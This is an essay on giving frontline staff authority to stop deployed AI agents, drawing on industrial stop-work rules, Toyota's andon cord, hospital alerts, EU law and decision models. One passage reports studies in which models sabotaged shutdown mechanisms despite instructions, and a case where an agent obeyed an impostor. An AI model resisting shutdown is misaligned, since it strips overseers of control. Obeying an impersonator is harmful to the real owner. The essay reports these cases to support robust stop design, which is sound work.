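# Distributed stop authority over deployed AI agents, and whether people use it

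## What stop authority is and what it takes to stop an AI agent

Stop authority is a person's recognised right to halt an activity or a system without first getting permission. Oil companies, chemical plants and electricity utilities commonly give it to everyone on a site, including contractors, so that whoever sees a danger can act on it. When many people hold the right, and not only a manager or a central team, it is called distributed stop authority. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through other software with limited human supervision. An organisation that runs one, such as a hospital or bank, now has to decide whether its frontline staff may stop it. Frontline staff here are the clerks, nurses, operators and on-call engineers who work with the agent or its results every day.

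Workers who have the right to stop work do not always use it. The RAD Group, a consulting firm in Texas, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries. Nearly all said their workplace had a stop-work policy, but more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, attributes these figures to the firm's director of training and does not give the wording of the questions or explain how the firm chose its respondents. The answers also record what people expected to do, which may differ from what they do. The 60% figure is therefore rough, but many workers probably do hold back. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide from a union that wants more of these rights, describes workers in many plants as "extremely reluctant" to pause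 or stop a job, especially on a large unit where a shutdown is expensive or looks expensive.

The number of people who hold the right to stop an agent is therefore a poor measure of stop authority in practice. A more useful measure is the usage rate, which is the number of stops divided by the number of occasions that called for one. Those occasions are hard to count because people rarely report the ones when nobody stopped the agent. People can fail to stop something that was going wrong (a missed stop) or stop something that was fine (a false stop).

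### Refusing, stopping and calling for help

Several different rights go by similar names, and a worker who has one of them may well lack the others.

In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, the US Supreme Court recognised a right to refuse work that the worker reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury, and federal rules forbid the employer to retaliate. But the right covers only the worker's own assignment, and according to Safety+Health, workers do not have the same protection when they stop the work of others. For example, a labourer may refuse to climb down into a badly shored trench, but the right does not extend to stopping the work of colleagues who are already in it.

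Stop-work authority is the form of stop authority used in industrial safety. It lets any worker halt a job they believe is unsafe, whoever is doing it. The United Steelworkers guide adds that the halt should last until workers, union and management are all satisfied that the hazard has been investigated and dealt with. No general American statute creates this right. It comes from company policy or a union contract, with a few narrow exceptions. For instance, crane operators on building sites must have the authority to stop and refuse a load whenever they have a safety concern.

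A policy that says "anyone can stop the job" often means, in practice, that anyone can stop a task but only a few people can stop the plant. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California wrote a rule for oil refineries that allows any employee, including a contractor's, to recommend that a unit shut down. Only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown, though that operator doesn't need management's approval. The union's own model procedure is similar. Workers step in directly when they see a dangerous job, but recommend a stop to a supervisor when they think a whole operation is dangerous.

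Andon, the device that Toyota's car plants made famous, requires less of the worker, who does not have to be sure that a stop is right or defend one afterwards. The worker pulls a cord or presses a button to call for help, and the assembly line stops only if nobody solves the problem in time.

All of these have counterparts in an office that uses an AI agent. A clerk who declines to approve the agent's draft payment is refusing, while one who switches the agent off for the whole department is exercising stop authority. A button that summons a colleague, and pauses the agent if no colleague comes, would be an andon. Most software lets staff reject an agent's output, and a manager may mistake that for the ability to stop the agent.

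### AI agents, and where people can stop them

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, applies four tests from earlier literature rather than proposing a definition. First, an agent has autonomy, meaning it does most of a task alone, though it may return to a person for critical decisions. Second, it pursues a goal complex enough to need breaking into parts, which in the catalogue means using tools at least three times in succession without step-by-step instructions. Third, it changes things outside the conversation, so it needs permission to write as well as read. Fourth, it copes with vague instructions and new tasks. An agent that has the wrong bank account number may send money to it before anyone catches the mistake, whereas an ordinary chatbot only gives the number to a reader,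 who may notice the error.

An AI agent has two main parts. A language model produces text, including requests such as "send this email", and a separate program carries out those requests using whatever accounts and passwords it holds. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, concludes that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures such as closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces.

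The table lists the places to intervene, from the smallest stop to the largest. The entries on who can act describe the usual arrangement, which may differ at a particular company.

| Level | What a stop does | What may carry on | Who can usually act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Blocks a single step, such as one payment | The agent moves to the next step or tries another route | The user, if the agent asks for approval |
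| One run | Ends the task in progress | Other runs, and tasks already scheduled | Whoever started the run |
| A workflow | Switches off the automation that starts the runs | Other workflows that use the same agent | The workflow's owner, or the IT department |
| Credentials | Removes the agent's access to accounts and tools | The program itself, and any access that has not yet expired | An identity or security administrator |
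| The model service | Stops the model answering | The program, and instructions it has already issued | The company that provides the model |

Perez divides the technical end more finely, into six sites: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the electricity supply. Different firms typically control these sites, and no single site provides a complete stop. If someone cuts the agent off from one tool, its program may retry or use another tool. If someone shuts down the program's server, someone else can restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that would have shown what went wrong.

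Each stop in the table affects more of the system than the one above it, and fewer people can make it. Frontline staff can generally use at most the stops in the top two rows, and the second only for runs they started themselves. Many agents run on a timer or at another department's request, so the nurse or clerk who receives the result never sees a cancel button.

Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done. A pause holds the agent so that it can resume, a shutdown ends its run and its access, and a rollback reverses its actions. Much of what agents do cannot be rolled back, such as sending an email or placing an order that the supplier has since shipped. An abrupt stop can also do damage. Chemical plants shut down in a fixed sequence because cutting the power mid-reaction can cause the release that the operators were trying to prevent, and an agent halted while moving customer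 records between databases could leave them in neither. I would not push the comparison far, because pausing most office agents for ten minutes does little harm.

### A kill switch that the clerk cannot reach

Okta sells software that controls which people and programs can log in to which systems, and it offers customers a "kill switch" for AI agents. As of June 2026, the switch was a manual procedure for administrators. Suppose an accounts clerk notices that an agent that pays her company's suppliers has begun paying some invoices twice. She doesn't have an administrator's account, so she has to find someone who does. The administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorization server, which issues the short-lived digital passes, called tokens, that the agent presents to other systems. The agent can get new tokens until all three are off. The tokens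 it already has stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them, and until then the agent may be able to keep paying invoices.

According to Okta's instructions, nothing triggers the switch automatically, including policy violations and anomalous behaviour. Customers who want to react quickly must set up their own monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for responding to them. Okta had listed automatic triggers as a planned feature.

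It is reasonable to keep this control away from the accounts department, because an authorization server may serve other programs as well, and few companies would want every clerk to be able to disable it. But stopping the invoice agent does not require disabling the whole server. A button that paused the payment run and paged the administrator would be enough, though the customer would have to build it.

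### The six steps of a stop

To stop an AI agent, someone must notice the fault, have the authority to act, decide to act, and reach a working control, and the agent must respond. Someone must then decide whether to restart it. If any of the first five steps fails, the agent keeps running, and all five failures look the same to an outside observer.

The other steps in stopping a system achieve little if nobody decides to stop it, as an escalator accident shows. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. According to Perez's account of the surveillance video, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, two of them pulled at him briefly, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them, though they needed no permission or expertise to do so. A transit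 employee finally pressed it, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was available both times, but two incidents cannot establish that the campaign made the difference.

Often the first difficulty in stopping an AI agent is noticing that it needs to be stopped. An agent can drift from its task through a series of steps that each look sensible, so no single step would prompt a reasonable person to stop it. Monitoring software may help. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened.

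Stop authority fails when the system doesn't authorize the person who is present. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent overheats a connected oven while the only person at home is a child without an account. A stop control can also fail because people don't know about it. Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

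AI agents differ from older machines in how they respond to a stop. A braking train keeps moving because it is heavy, but an AI model may produce instructions that defeat the stop. In more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues, whose results Perez summarises, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those tests were contrived. In a set of realistic, benign scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at roughly 16%. Nobody has measured the rate for agents at work in companies, but these results are reason enough to put the stop in the program and its permissions, where the model cannot alter it, rather than in the model's instructions.

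An agent can also obey too readily. In a case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Distributing stop authority increases this risk, because it gives an impostor more people to impersonate. The risk matters less if the widely shared power is only a power to pause.

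Restart authority, the right to decide that halted work may resume, gets much less attention than the stop button. In industrial practice, most of the procedure comes after the stop. The United Steelworkers guide sets out nine steps, and stopping is only the first. The others include investigating, correcting the hazard, reaching consensus to resume, and recording what happened. The guide also requires the hazard to be resolved before management can give the job to someone more willing to do it. Such a safeguard is even easier to bypass with an agent, because a colleague who never heard why it stopped may be able to restart it with one click.

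### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. Article 14(4)(d) covers the decision not to use the system or to override its output, so the Act requires that overseers be able to refuse as well as stop.

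The clause has two limits that matter for frontline staff. First, it applies only to high-risk systems, a legal category based on what the system is for, which includes an agent that screens job applicants but not one that reorders stationery. Second, the stop button is for the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it could choose every clerk in the building or just one person at head office.

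Deployers also have a duty to stop. Article 26(5), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. The duty falls on the organisation, and the article does not specify which employee may order the suspension.

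Neither duty applies yet. Under a 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

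Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. The total of 40 slightly overstates how rare these requirements are, because thirteen of the instruments are American state laws all about companion chatbots, and around ten more are voluntary principles, standards or company policies, which could hardly bind anyone.

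Only three of the surveyed instruments provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU Act, the older of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law. The others provide for suspending a service or revoking a licence. Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. No instrument in the survey specifies who may authorise a return to service. Almost all of them rely on what the regulated firm knows and give no role to a bystander, such as the railway passenger who can pull the alarm.

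Governments can also stop AI centrally. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Such an order affects every user of a model at once, but it doesn't help a clerk who needs to quickly halt one agent in an accounts department.

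## Models of when a person will use the right to stop

Suppose the accounts clerk has a pause button for the invoice agent, but only suspects that it is paying invoices twice. If she stops it and nothing was wrong, the payments go out late and she has to explain herself. If she leaves it running and she was right, the company loses money. Whether she presses the button depends on how likely she thinks the fault is, how bad each mistake would be for her, and whether she expects a colleague to press it first.

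### The stopping threshold

Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease and have no further test for it. Treatment may harm a healthy patient, and a sick patient may suffer without it. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate the standard solution, which they credit to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above a certain threshold. The same reasoning gives a stopping threshold, the probability of harm above which a person should stop the agent.

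Let p be the probability that the fault is real, C the cost of a false stop, and L the loss that a justified stop prevents, net of what the stop itself costs. On average, stopping gains pL and loses (1 − p)C. The two are equal at

p* = C / (C + L)

and above p* it is better to stop. Only the ratio of C to L matters, so any unit will do.

If a false stop costs a company 10,000 and a justified stop prevents a loss of 1,000,000, the company's threshold for stopping the agent is 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1%. If its staff stopped the agent every time the risk was exactly 1%, 99 stops in 100 would be false. Those 99 would cost 990,000 and the other would save 1,000,000, leaving the company 10,000 better off. A manager who judged each stop by whether it uncovered a fault would conclude that the staff were overreacting, even though their stops had saved the company money overall.

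The clerk neither pays the 10,000 nor keeps the million. Her risks are more personal. A commentary on construction sites from IRMI, a publisher of guidance on risk and insurance, mentions being ridiculed for misreading the situation and having a supervisor decide afterwards that the stop was unnecessary. If, for example, she loses 10 units from a false stop and gains 20 from a justified one, her threshold is 10 / 30, or 33%.

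When the clerk puts the chance of a fault between 1% and 33%, stopping the agent is in the company's interest but not in hers, so she will not stop it. At 20%, stopping would on average gain the company 192,000 and leave her 4 worse off. She can be honest, well trained and right about the odds, and still leave the agent running. One safety manager told the IRMI commentator that he could not recall a single stop in roughly ten years of running such a policy. Either private thresholds far above the company's or a very safe site would produce that record.

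The obvious remedy is to reduce what the clerk personally loses from a mistaken stop, but the reduction has to be large. Halving the loss to 5 lowers her threshold only to 20%. To match the company's 1%, either her loss must fall to 0.2 or her benefit from a justified stop must rise to 1,000. A rule against punishing people who stop work may not reduce the loss nearly enough, because it doesn't prevent teasing. She also loses something when she is right. If she loses 10 with every stop and gains 20 only when the stop is justified, her threshold is 50%.

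The gap between a person's threshold for stopping work and the company's is probably wider for AI agents doing office work than for dangerous physical work. A labourer who stops a job in a badly shored trench may be saving his own life, so his private benefit is enormous and his threshold is very low. An employee who stops an agent from making a duplicate payment is saving the company's money. The company's threshold can also be too high if much of the harm falls on patients or customers and the company doesn't pay for it.

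Besides stopping an agent or leaving it running, a person can often check it first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors two thresholds. They do nothing below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between. Pausing an agent to inspect it is a kind of test. Suppose a pause costs the company 100, the check always finds the truth, and no harm happens in the meantime. Pausing then beats doing nothing once the risk passes 0.01%, and it beats an outright stop until the risk reaches 99%. Real checks miss things, which narrows the range, and the cost of a pause varies from agent to agent. Still, a cheap pause lets people act on suspicions too weak to justify a full stop.

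People seem to respond to these quantities, at least roughly. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave written cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia to 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm got worse, as the model predicts. But a version of the model that added regret and intuition matched their choices better than the calculation alone, even though the researchers had supplied the calculated threshold with the basic cases. A clerk who fears blame for a needless stop more than blame for a missed fault will have a higher threshold than the calculation suggests.

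### The volunteer's dilemma

The threshold applies to one person deciding alone. When a whole department can pause the agent, the clerk has another reason to hold back, since somebody else may stop it.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game. N people all know that someone should act, and they choose whether to act at the same time, without talking. If at least one of them acts, everyone gains b, and each person who acts gives up c, which is less than b. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything.

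A person alone acts, because b − c is better than nothing. In a group, the usual solution is the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing theirs. Let q be each person's probability of holding back. Acting yields b − c for certain. Holding back yields b unless all the others hold back too, so on average it yields b(1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives q^(N−1) = c/b. Nobody acts when all N people hold back, so

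P(nobody acts) = q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the burden of acting is 30% of its benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 9% with two people and about 26% with ten, and it approaches 30% as the group grows. Each additional person might act, but also gives everyone else more reason to leave it to others, and in this model the second effect is larger. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance that nobody acts still rises with group size even if only one of the people who offer has to act.

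The game also has equilibria in which exactly one person acts and the rest rely on her. People usually need coordination to reach one of these, and naming a responsible person in advance provides it. She knows that nobody else will act, so she faces the same choice as if she were alone. This works only while she is present and paying attention. If the others leave everything to her and she is away on 30% of occasions, the result is no better than with a large group in which nobody is responsible. The others should therefore keep the right to stop the agent, and a deputy should cover her absences.

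It also matters whom the organisation names. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) modelled groups in which some people lose less by acting than others. In the mixed equilibrium, where people randomise, the person with the least to lose is the least likely to act. If three people see someone drowning and only one can swim, the theory predicts that the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer. Diekmann then tested the theory in two-person games with students in Mannheim. When students had very little to lose by acting and their partner had a lot to lose, only 5% held back, against a predicted 50%. When the positions were reversed, 81% held back, against a predicted 10%. The results for groups of five were unclear. People apparently expect the person with the least to lose to act, so a sensible choice for the named role is someone who can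 stop an agent without embarrassment, such as a shift lead whose job already includes it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A right held by many people can also produce too many stops. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can launch something that affects everybody, such as twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols. All of them mean well, but each judges the plan separately and with some error. If the plan is bad, one overoptimistic country is enough to carry it out. The reverse problem arises when any one member can block something good, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. Distributed stop authority is a power to block, so the most worried person decides whether the agent is stopped.

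If each of N people has a probability f of making a false stop during a shift, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − (1 − f)^N. For fifty people who are each careful enough to make a false stop in only one shift in 100, that chance is about 39%.

| People who can stop the agent | Each person's chance of acting on a known fault | Chance that nobody acts on it | Chance of at least one false stop in a shift |
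|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 2% | 29% | 39% |

The two middle columns come from the volunteer's dilemma with c/b at 0.3, and the last column comes from the formula for false stops. Together they suggest that distributing stop authority widely increases both missed stops and false ones. But the two models rest on different assumptions. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows that a stop is right but wants someone else to bear the burden of making it. In the unilateralist's curse, people act on their own judgement, which is sometimes wrong. Reducing the personal burden of a stop leads to fewer missed stops and may well lead to more false ones.

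How much that matters depends on what a false stop costs. If each one costs 10,000 and we count at most one per shift, false stops among fifty people would cost about 3,900 a shift on average. Preventing one loss of 1,000,000 about every 250 shifts would cover that. If a false stop cost only 100, the average would be about 39 a shift, which hardly anyone would notice. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse is milder when people can undo the action, which is a good argument for letting frontline staff trigger a pause that a colleague can quickly lift.

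Bostrom and colleagues also propose that people in this position should hold back more. Members of a group might pool what they know, take a vote or leave the decision to one person. Someone who can't consult the others should ask how much her evidence would be worth if she were the most pessimistic person in the group. This advice is reasonable for a country with a fleet of aerosol planes, but it could easily do harm if a clerk followed it, because the payments continue while people vote. Bostrom and colleagues warn that extra conformity makes matters worse in a group that is already biased against acting alone. The RAD Group's poll of workers suggests that many workplaces have this bias.

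### Where the assumptions fail

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that as a group grows, each person is less likely to act and the group is more likely to have no one act at all. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew.

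A likely reason is that people differ in their willingness to help. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, ran a game in which a "victim" lost a point every second until a bystander gave up four points to help. With more bystanders, each one waited longer, and the share who were never willing to help rose from 25% to 35%. Yet victims got help in 75% of rounds with one bystander, 93% with two and 98% with four. About 30% of bystanders never helped in any condition, but a group of four rarely consists only of such people. This is a reason to give more than one person the right to stop, whatever the equilibrium formula implies. The reason is weaker where the whole workplace disapproves of stopping, because the people added would mostly be unwilling to use the right.

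People do not always treat a colleague's willingness to act as an excuse not to. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate forum comments for hate speech. They then offered everyone in a team a bonus if at least one member did a second round. Between 51% and 55% volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300, compared with 68% when the bonus depended only on the worker's own choice. Sharing the task therefore reduced volunteering, but team size made no difference. Contrary to the model's prediction, workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves. This is only a correlation, but if it also holds for stopping agents, staff who see colleagues pause one may become more willing to do so too. Unlike rating more comments, though, stopping an agent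 may make colleagues resentful.

In a follow-up with 338 people, volunteering fell from 72% in teams of 3 to 55% in teams of 30 when the researchers said they would not use the extra ratings. When the ratings mattered, it fell from 73% to 64%, a decline that was not statistically significant. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that a sense of purpose makes people think less about strategy. With so few people in each condition, the difference between the two declines is weak evidence for this explanation.

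Both group models also simplify what people know. The dilemma assumes that everyone knows about the fault, but the clerk may be the only one who has noticed the duplicate invoices. She is then in effect alone, and she may not realise it if ten colleagues receive the same payment report. An alert addressed to her by name would remove the doubt. The 39% figure assumes that people err independently. If fifty people rely on one dashboard and the same bad reading misleads them all, the chance of a false stop in a shift falls towards 1%, but they will also miss the same faults. Unsure people tend to look at how others are reacting, and they may take a calm office as a sign that nothing is wrong. Bystander experiments test this effect directly.

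Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, distinguishes games in which people choose without seeing what others do from games in which they can watch each other. When they can watch, each person decides how long to wait in the hope that someone else goes first, and the delay itself does harm. Diekmann's formula covers only whether anyone acts, not how soon. If four clerks wait for each other all afternoon while an agent wrongly pays invoices, the agent has done most of its damage by the time one of them pauses it.

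For these reasons the models are useful for predicting the direction of a change but poor at predicting how often people will use the right to stop. In a group of ten, the predicted chance that nobody acts is 8% if the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit and 57% if it is six tenths, and nobody has measured that ratio for people who work with AI agents. The prediction that a greater burden discourages action has better support, provided that the burden is what the person feels. Among Hillenbrand and colleagues' workers, how exhausting, dull or upsetting they found the work predicted who volunteered for a second round, but the time they had needed for the first round did not. A pause button that takes two seconds to press can still be a burden to use for a clerk who expects to spend the rest of the week defending her decision.

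## Counts and direct observation of how often people stop work

Models can suggest what would make people stop an agent more or less often, but measuring how often they do requires counting stops. The best-known counts come from car factories, where assembly workers have pulled andon cords for decades. These are easy to misread as counts of stoppages, but a pull is a call for help and usually doesn't stop the line.

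### What happens when a worker pulls the cord

Suppose a worker on an assembly line finds that a seatbelt bolt will not tighten. She pulls a cord or, in some plants, presses a button. Her workstation's number lights up on an overhead board and a tune plays, but the line keeps moving while her team leader comes to help. According to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, they have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to fix the bolt before the line stops. If they fix it, the leader pulls the cord again to keep the line moving.

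If they need longer, the line stops at the next fixed position, where one complete cycle of work ends. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon*, stopping at any other moment would interrupt everyone else mid-task and might cause assembly mistakes.

Only one section of the line stops. Small stocks of part-built cars between sections keep the next one supplied for a few minutes. An alarm sounds before the restart, and the workers then have to get back into step as they start up one after another. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that the leader should use quiet periods to investigate what caused the earlier calls.

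With a fixed-position stop, the line stops unless someone cancels the call, so it stops even if the worker's leader never arrives. Other versions lack this default. In the one Flinchbaugh (1998) describes, the team leader decides whether the line stops. Mark Graban, the management consultant who writes Lean Blog, has seen a hospital send its "stop the line" signals to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. A nurse who used that system could end up with neither help nor a stop.

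Answering calls within seconds takes a lot of staff. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* describes Graban's 2012 visit to a Toyota plant in Japan, where he noted roughly one team leader for every eight workers. From a walkway above the line, he saw frequent calls for help and one stop. A single tour cannot establish the ratio of calls to stops, but it does show that calls can far outnumber stops.

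Even Toyota has blurred the difference between a pull and a line stop. Toyota UK Magazine's *Andon* (2016) told readers that a pull "automatically halts production". When a reader questioned this in 2021, the company replied that the line stops only if the team can't resolve the problem in the time available.

Andon makes speaking up less risky for a worker, but it doesn't remove the risk. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) points out that the lamp shows everyone whose station has the problem, and that a supervisor walks over to it. If the worker ignores a loose bolt instead, nothing happens to her that day, and a colleague or a customer finds it later. How readily she stops the line therefore still depends on how the supervisor treats her when she turns out to be wrong.

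### Toyota's 2,000 pulls and Ford's two

A comparison often repeated in writing about andon comes from *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC report of 27 February 2007. Schifferes wrote that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

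He did not say where either number came from, how many people worked at each plant, how many faults they encountered, or how many of the pulls stopped the line. He opens with a Toyota worker whose pull stops the line, so he may not have known that most pulls don't.

Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* gives a much higher figure for Georgetown, about 5,000 pulls a day on a line building 2,000 vehicles, taken from the plant's own online tour. That would be 25,000 pulls in a five-day week, more than twelve times the BBC's number. The figures may date from different years, and the BBC's might cover only part of the plant or count stops rather than calls. Neither source gives enough detail to tell.

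Industry Today's *Power to the People*, a profile of the plant from about 2003, puts its workforce at more than 7,000. With 7,000 workers, the BBC's figure works out at one pull per worker every three and a half weeks, and the online tour's at three or four per worker every week. Assembly workers would have pulled more often than either average, since many of the 7,000 had other jobs.

Even with these doubts, Toyota's workers pulled the cord far more often than Ford's, though the ratio of a thousand to one is unreliable. If Dearborn had a tenth of Georgetown's workforce, its workers would still have pulled the cord 200 times a week at the rate the BBC reported for Toyota, so a smaller plant cannot explain why they pulled it only twice. Better trucks could explain it only if Ford's workers met about a hundredth as many problems, which is hard to believe of a plant that had just opened.

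We still can't tell from two pulls a week how many faults Ford's workers let through without telling anyone. They may have told a supervisor instead, or marked a truck for repair after it left the line. A former Ford coach told Graban that people at his own plant, which had won a prize for its methods, talked about keeping the line running and fixing things in the repair bays.

In Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007, since updated), Graban reports a fuller explanation than mistrust from Liker, who knew the Dearborn project. Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had created team leaders to answer the calls. Then its finance department decided to compare Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, which built the same trucks without team leaders, and warned that it would abolish the role if the team leaders did not prove their value. That is hard to prove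 in such a comparison, because the accounts show team leaders' wages immediately but may never show the faults they prevented. Liker believes the approach would have worked with more time, but admits that he can't prove it.

The evidence about Ford since then is mostly hearsay and includes no new count of cord pulls. Graban asked former Ford staff about it for Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). They mostly told him that people became more open about problems under Alan Mulally, the chief executive from 2006 to 2014, and that much of this openness has since been lost. But almost all of them had left the company between 2003 and 2008. Graban also read roughly sixty online reviews by workers at three Ford plants for Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message*. A worker in Louisville wrote in December 2025, "The line doesn't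 stop." Workers at BMW and Mercedes plants made similar complaints. Graban is writing a book about why people stay silent at work, and he concedes that the answers suit his thesis.

### Alerts at a Seattle hospital

On a visit to Japan in 2002, executives from Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, watched Toyota's workers stop the production line, and they built a similar system to protect patients. According to Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms*, any employee must stop and report an activity that could further harm a patient, and a patient safety specialist then responds.

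According to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*, the hospital's staff made their 50,000th alert in September 2014. By the end of that year they averaged 879 alerts, apparently per month, and the hospital was aiming for 1,000. With about 5,000 employees, 879 a month is roughly one alert per person every six months. The average since 2002 had been about 350 a month, so use had grown considerably.

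Not all of the 50,000 alerts stopped work. For example, an employee in human resources made one because a strip of yellow tape had come loose on a staircase. She was right to report it, and someone fixed it by the next day, but nobody had to halt any treatment.

An incident from 2005 shows that the number of alerts can differ from the number of stops, even in a serious case. A nurse saw a physician depart from the protocol for a procedure and asked him to stop. He refused. She made an alert, and the leader who answered it thanked her and ordered the physician to stop, which he did. The physician then berated her for reporting him, so she made a second alert, and another leader took him off duty while the hospital investigated. A log would record two alerts and one halted procedure, but not that the nurse's own attempt to stop it had failed, or that it stopped only because a manager was willing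 to overrule a physician.

The rising total is good evidence that employees became more willing to report or found it easier, but weaker evidence that patients became safer. Liability claims against the hospital fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015, but the institute, which promotes the hospital's methods, doesn't compare this with other hospitals over the same decade. A target of 1,000 alerts a month can also distort the count, since the easiest way to reach it is to report more minor problems, such as loose tape.

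### What a count leaves out

Company logs of stop-work authority seem closer to what an employer needs, because they record halted jobs rather than calls for help. Two of the companies that spoke to Safety+Health gave numbers. Cascade Environmental, a drilling and clean-up firm, has about 30 stops a year, and rewards employees who use the authority well with "Cascade Coins" and a mention in a company-wide email. At Baker Hughes, an oilfield company, employees stopped work at customers' wells 50 times in one year because of process safety risks, such as fires and major leaks. That was 84% more than the year before, which implies about 27 stops that year.

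The company's safety chief credits a 2017 integration of its safety processes in the field. He may be right, but the same rise could have come from more wells or more dangerous ones. Let W be the number of occasions that warranted a stop, u the share of them on which someone stopped, and F the number of false stops. Then

stops in the log = uW + F

The company sees only the total number of stops. To calculate the usage rate, u, it has to leave false stops out of the numerator, or they will offset missed stops. The table gives three hypothetical sites that would report the same total.

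| Site | Occasions that warranted a stop | Justified stops | False stops | Stops in the log | Usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly safe, and people speak up | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% |
| Dangerous, and most people stay silent | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| Very safe, and people are nervous | 10 | 9 | 41 | 50 | 90% |

An executive who received only the fifth column would treat all three sites alike. But the dangerous site missed 950 stops in the period, while the nervous site missed one and is losing time to false stops. Whether those false stops matter depends on how much time each one takes.

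Low counts are just as ambiguous, as with the safety manager's ten years without a stop. A successful programme can also lower the count. If workers report a recurring fault and engineers eliminate it, W falls, and the number of stops may fall with it even though people are as willing to stop as before.

### Landings that pilots should have broken off

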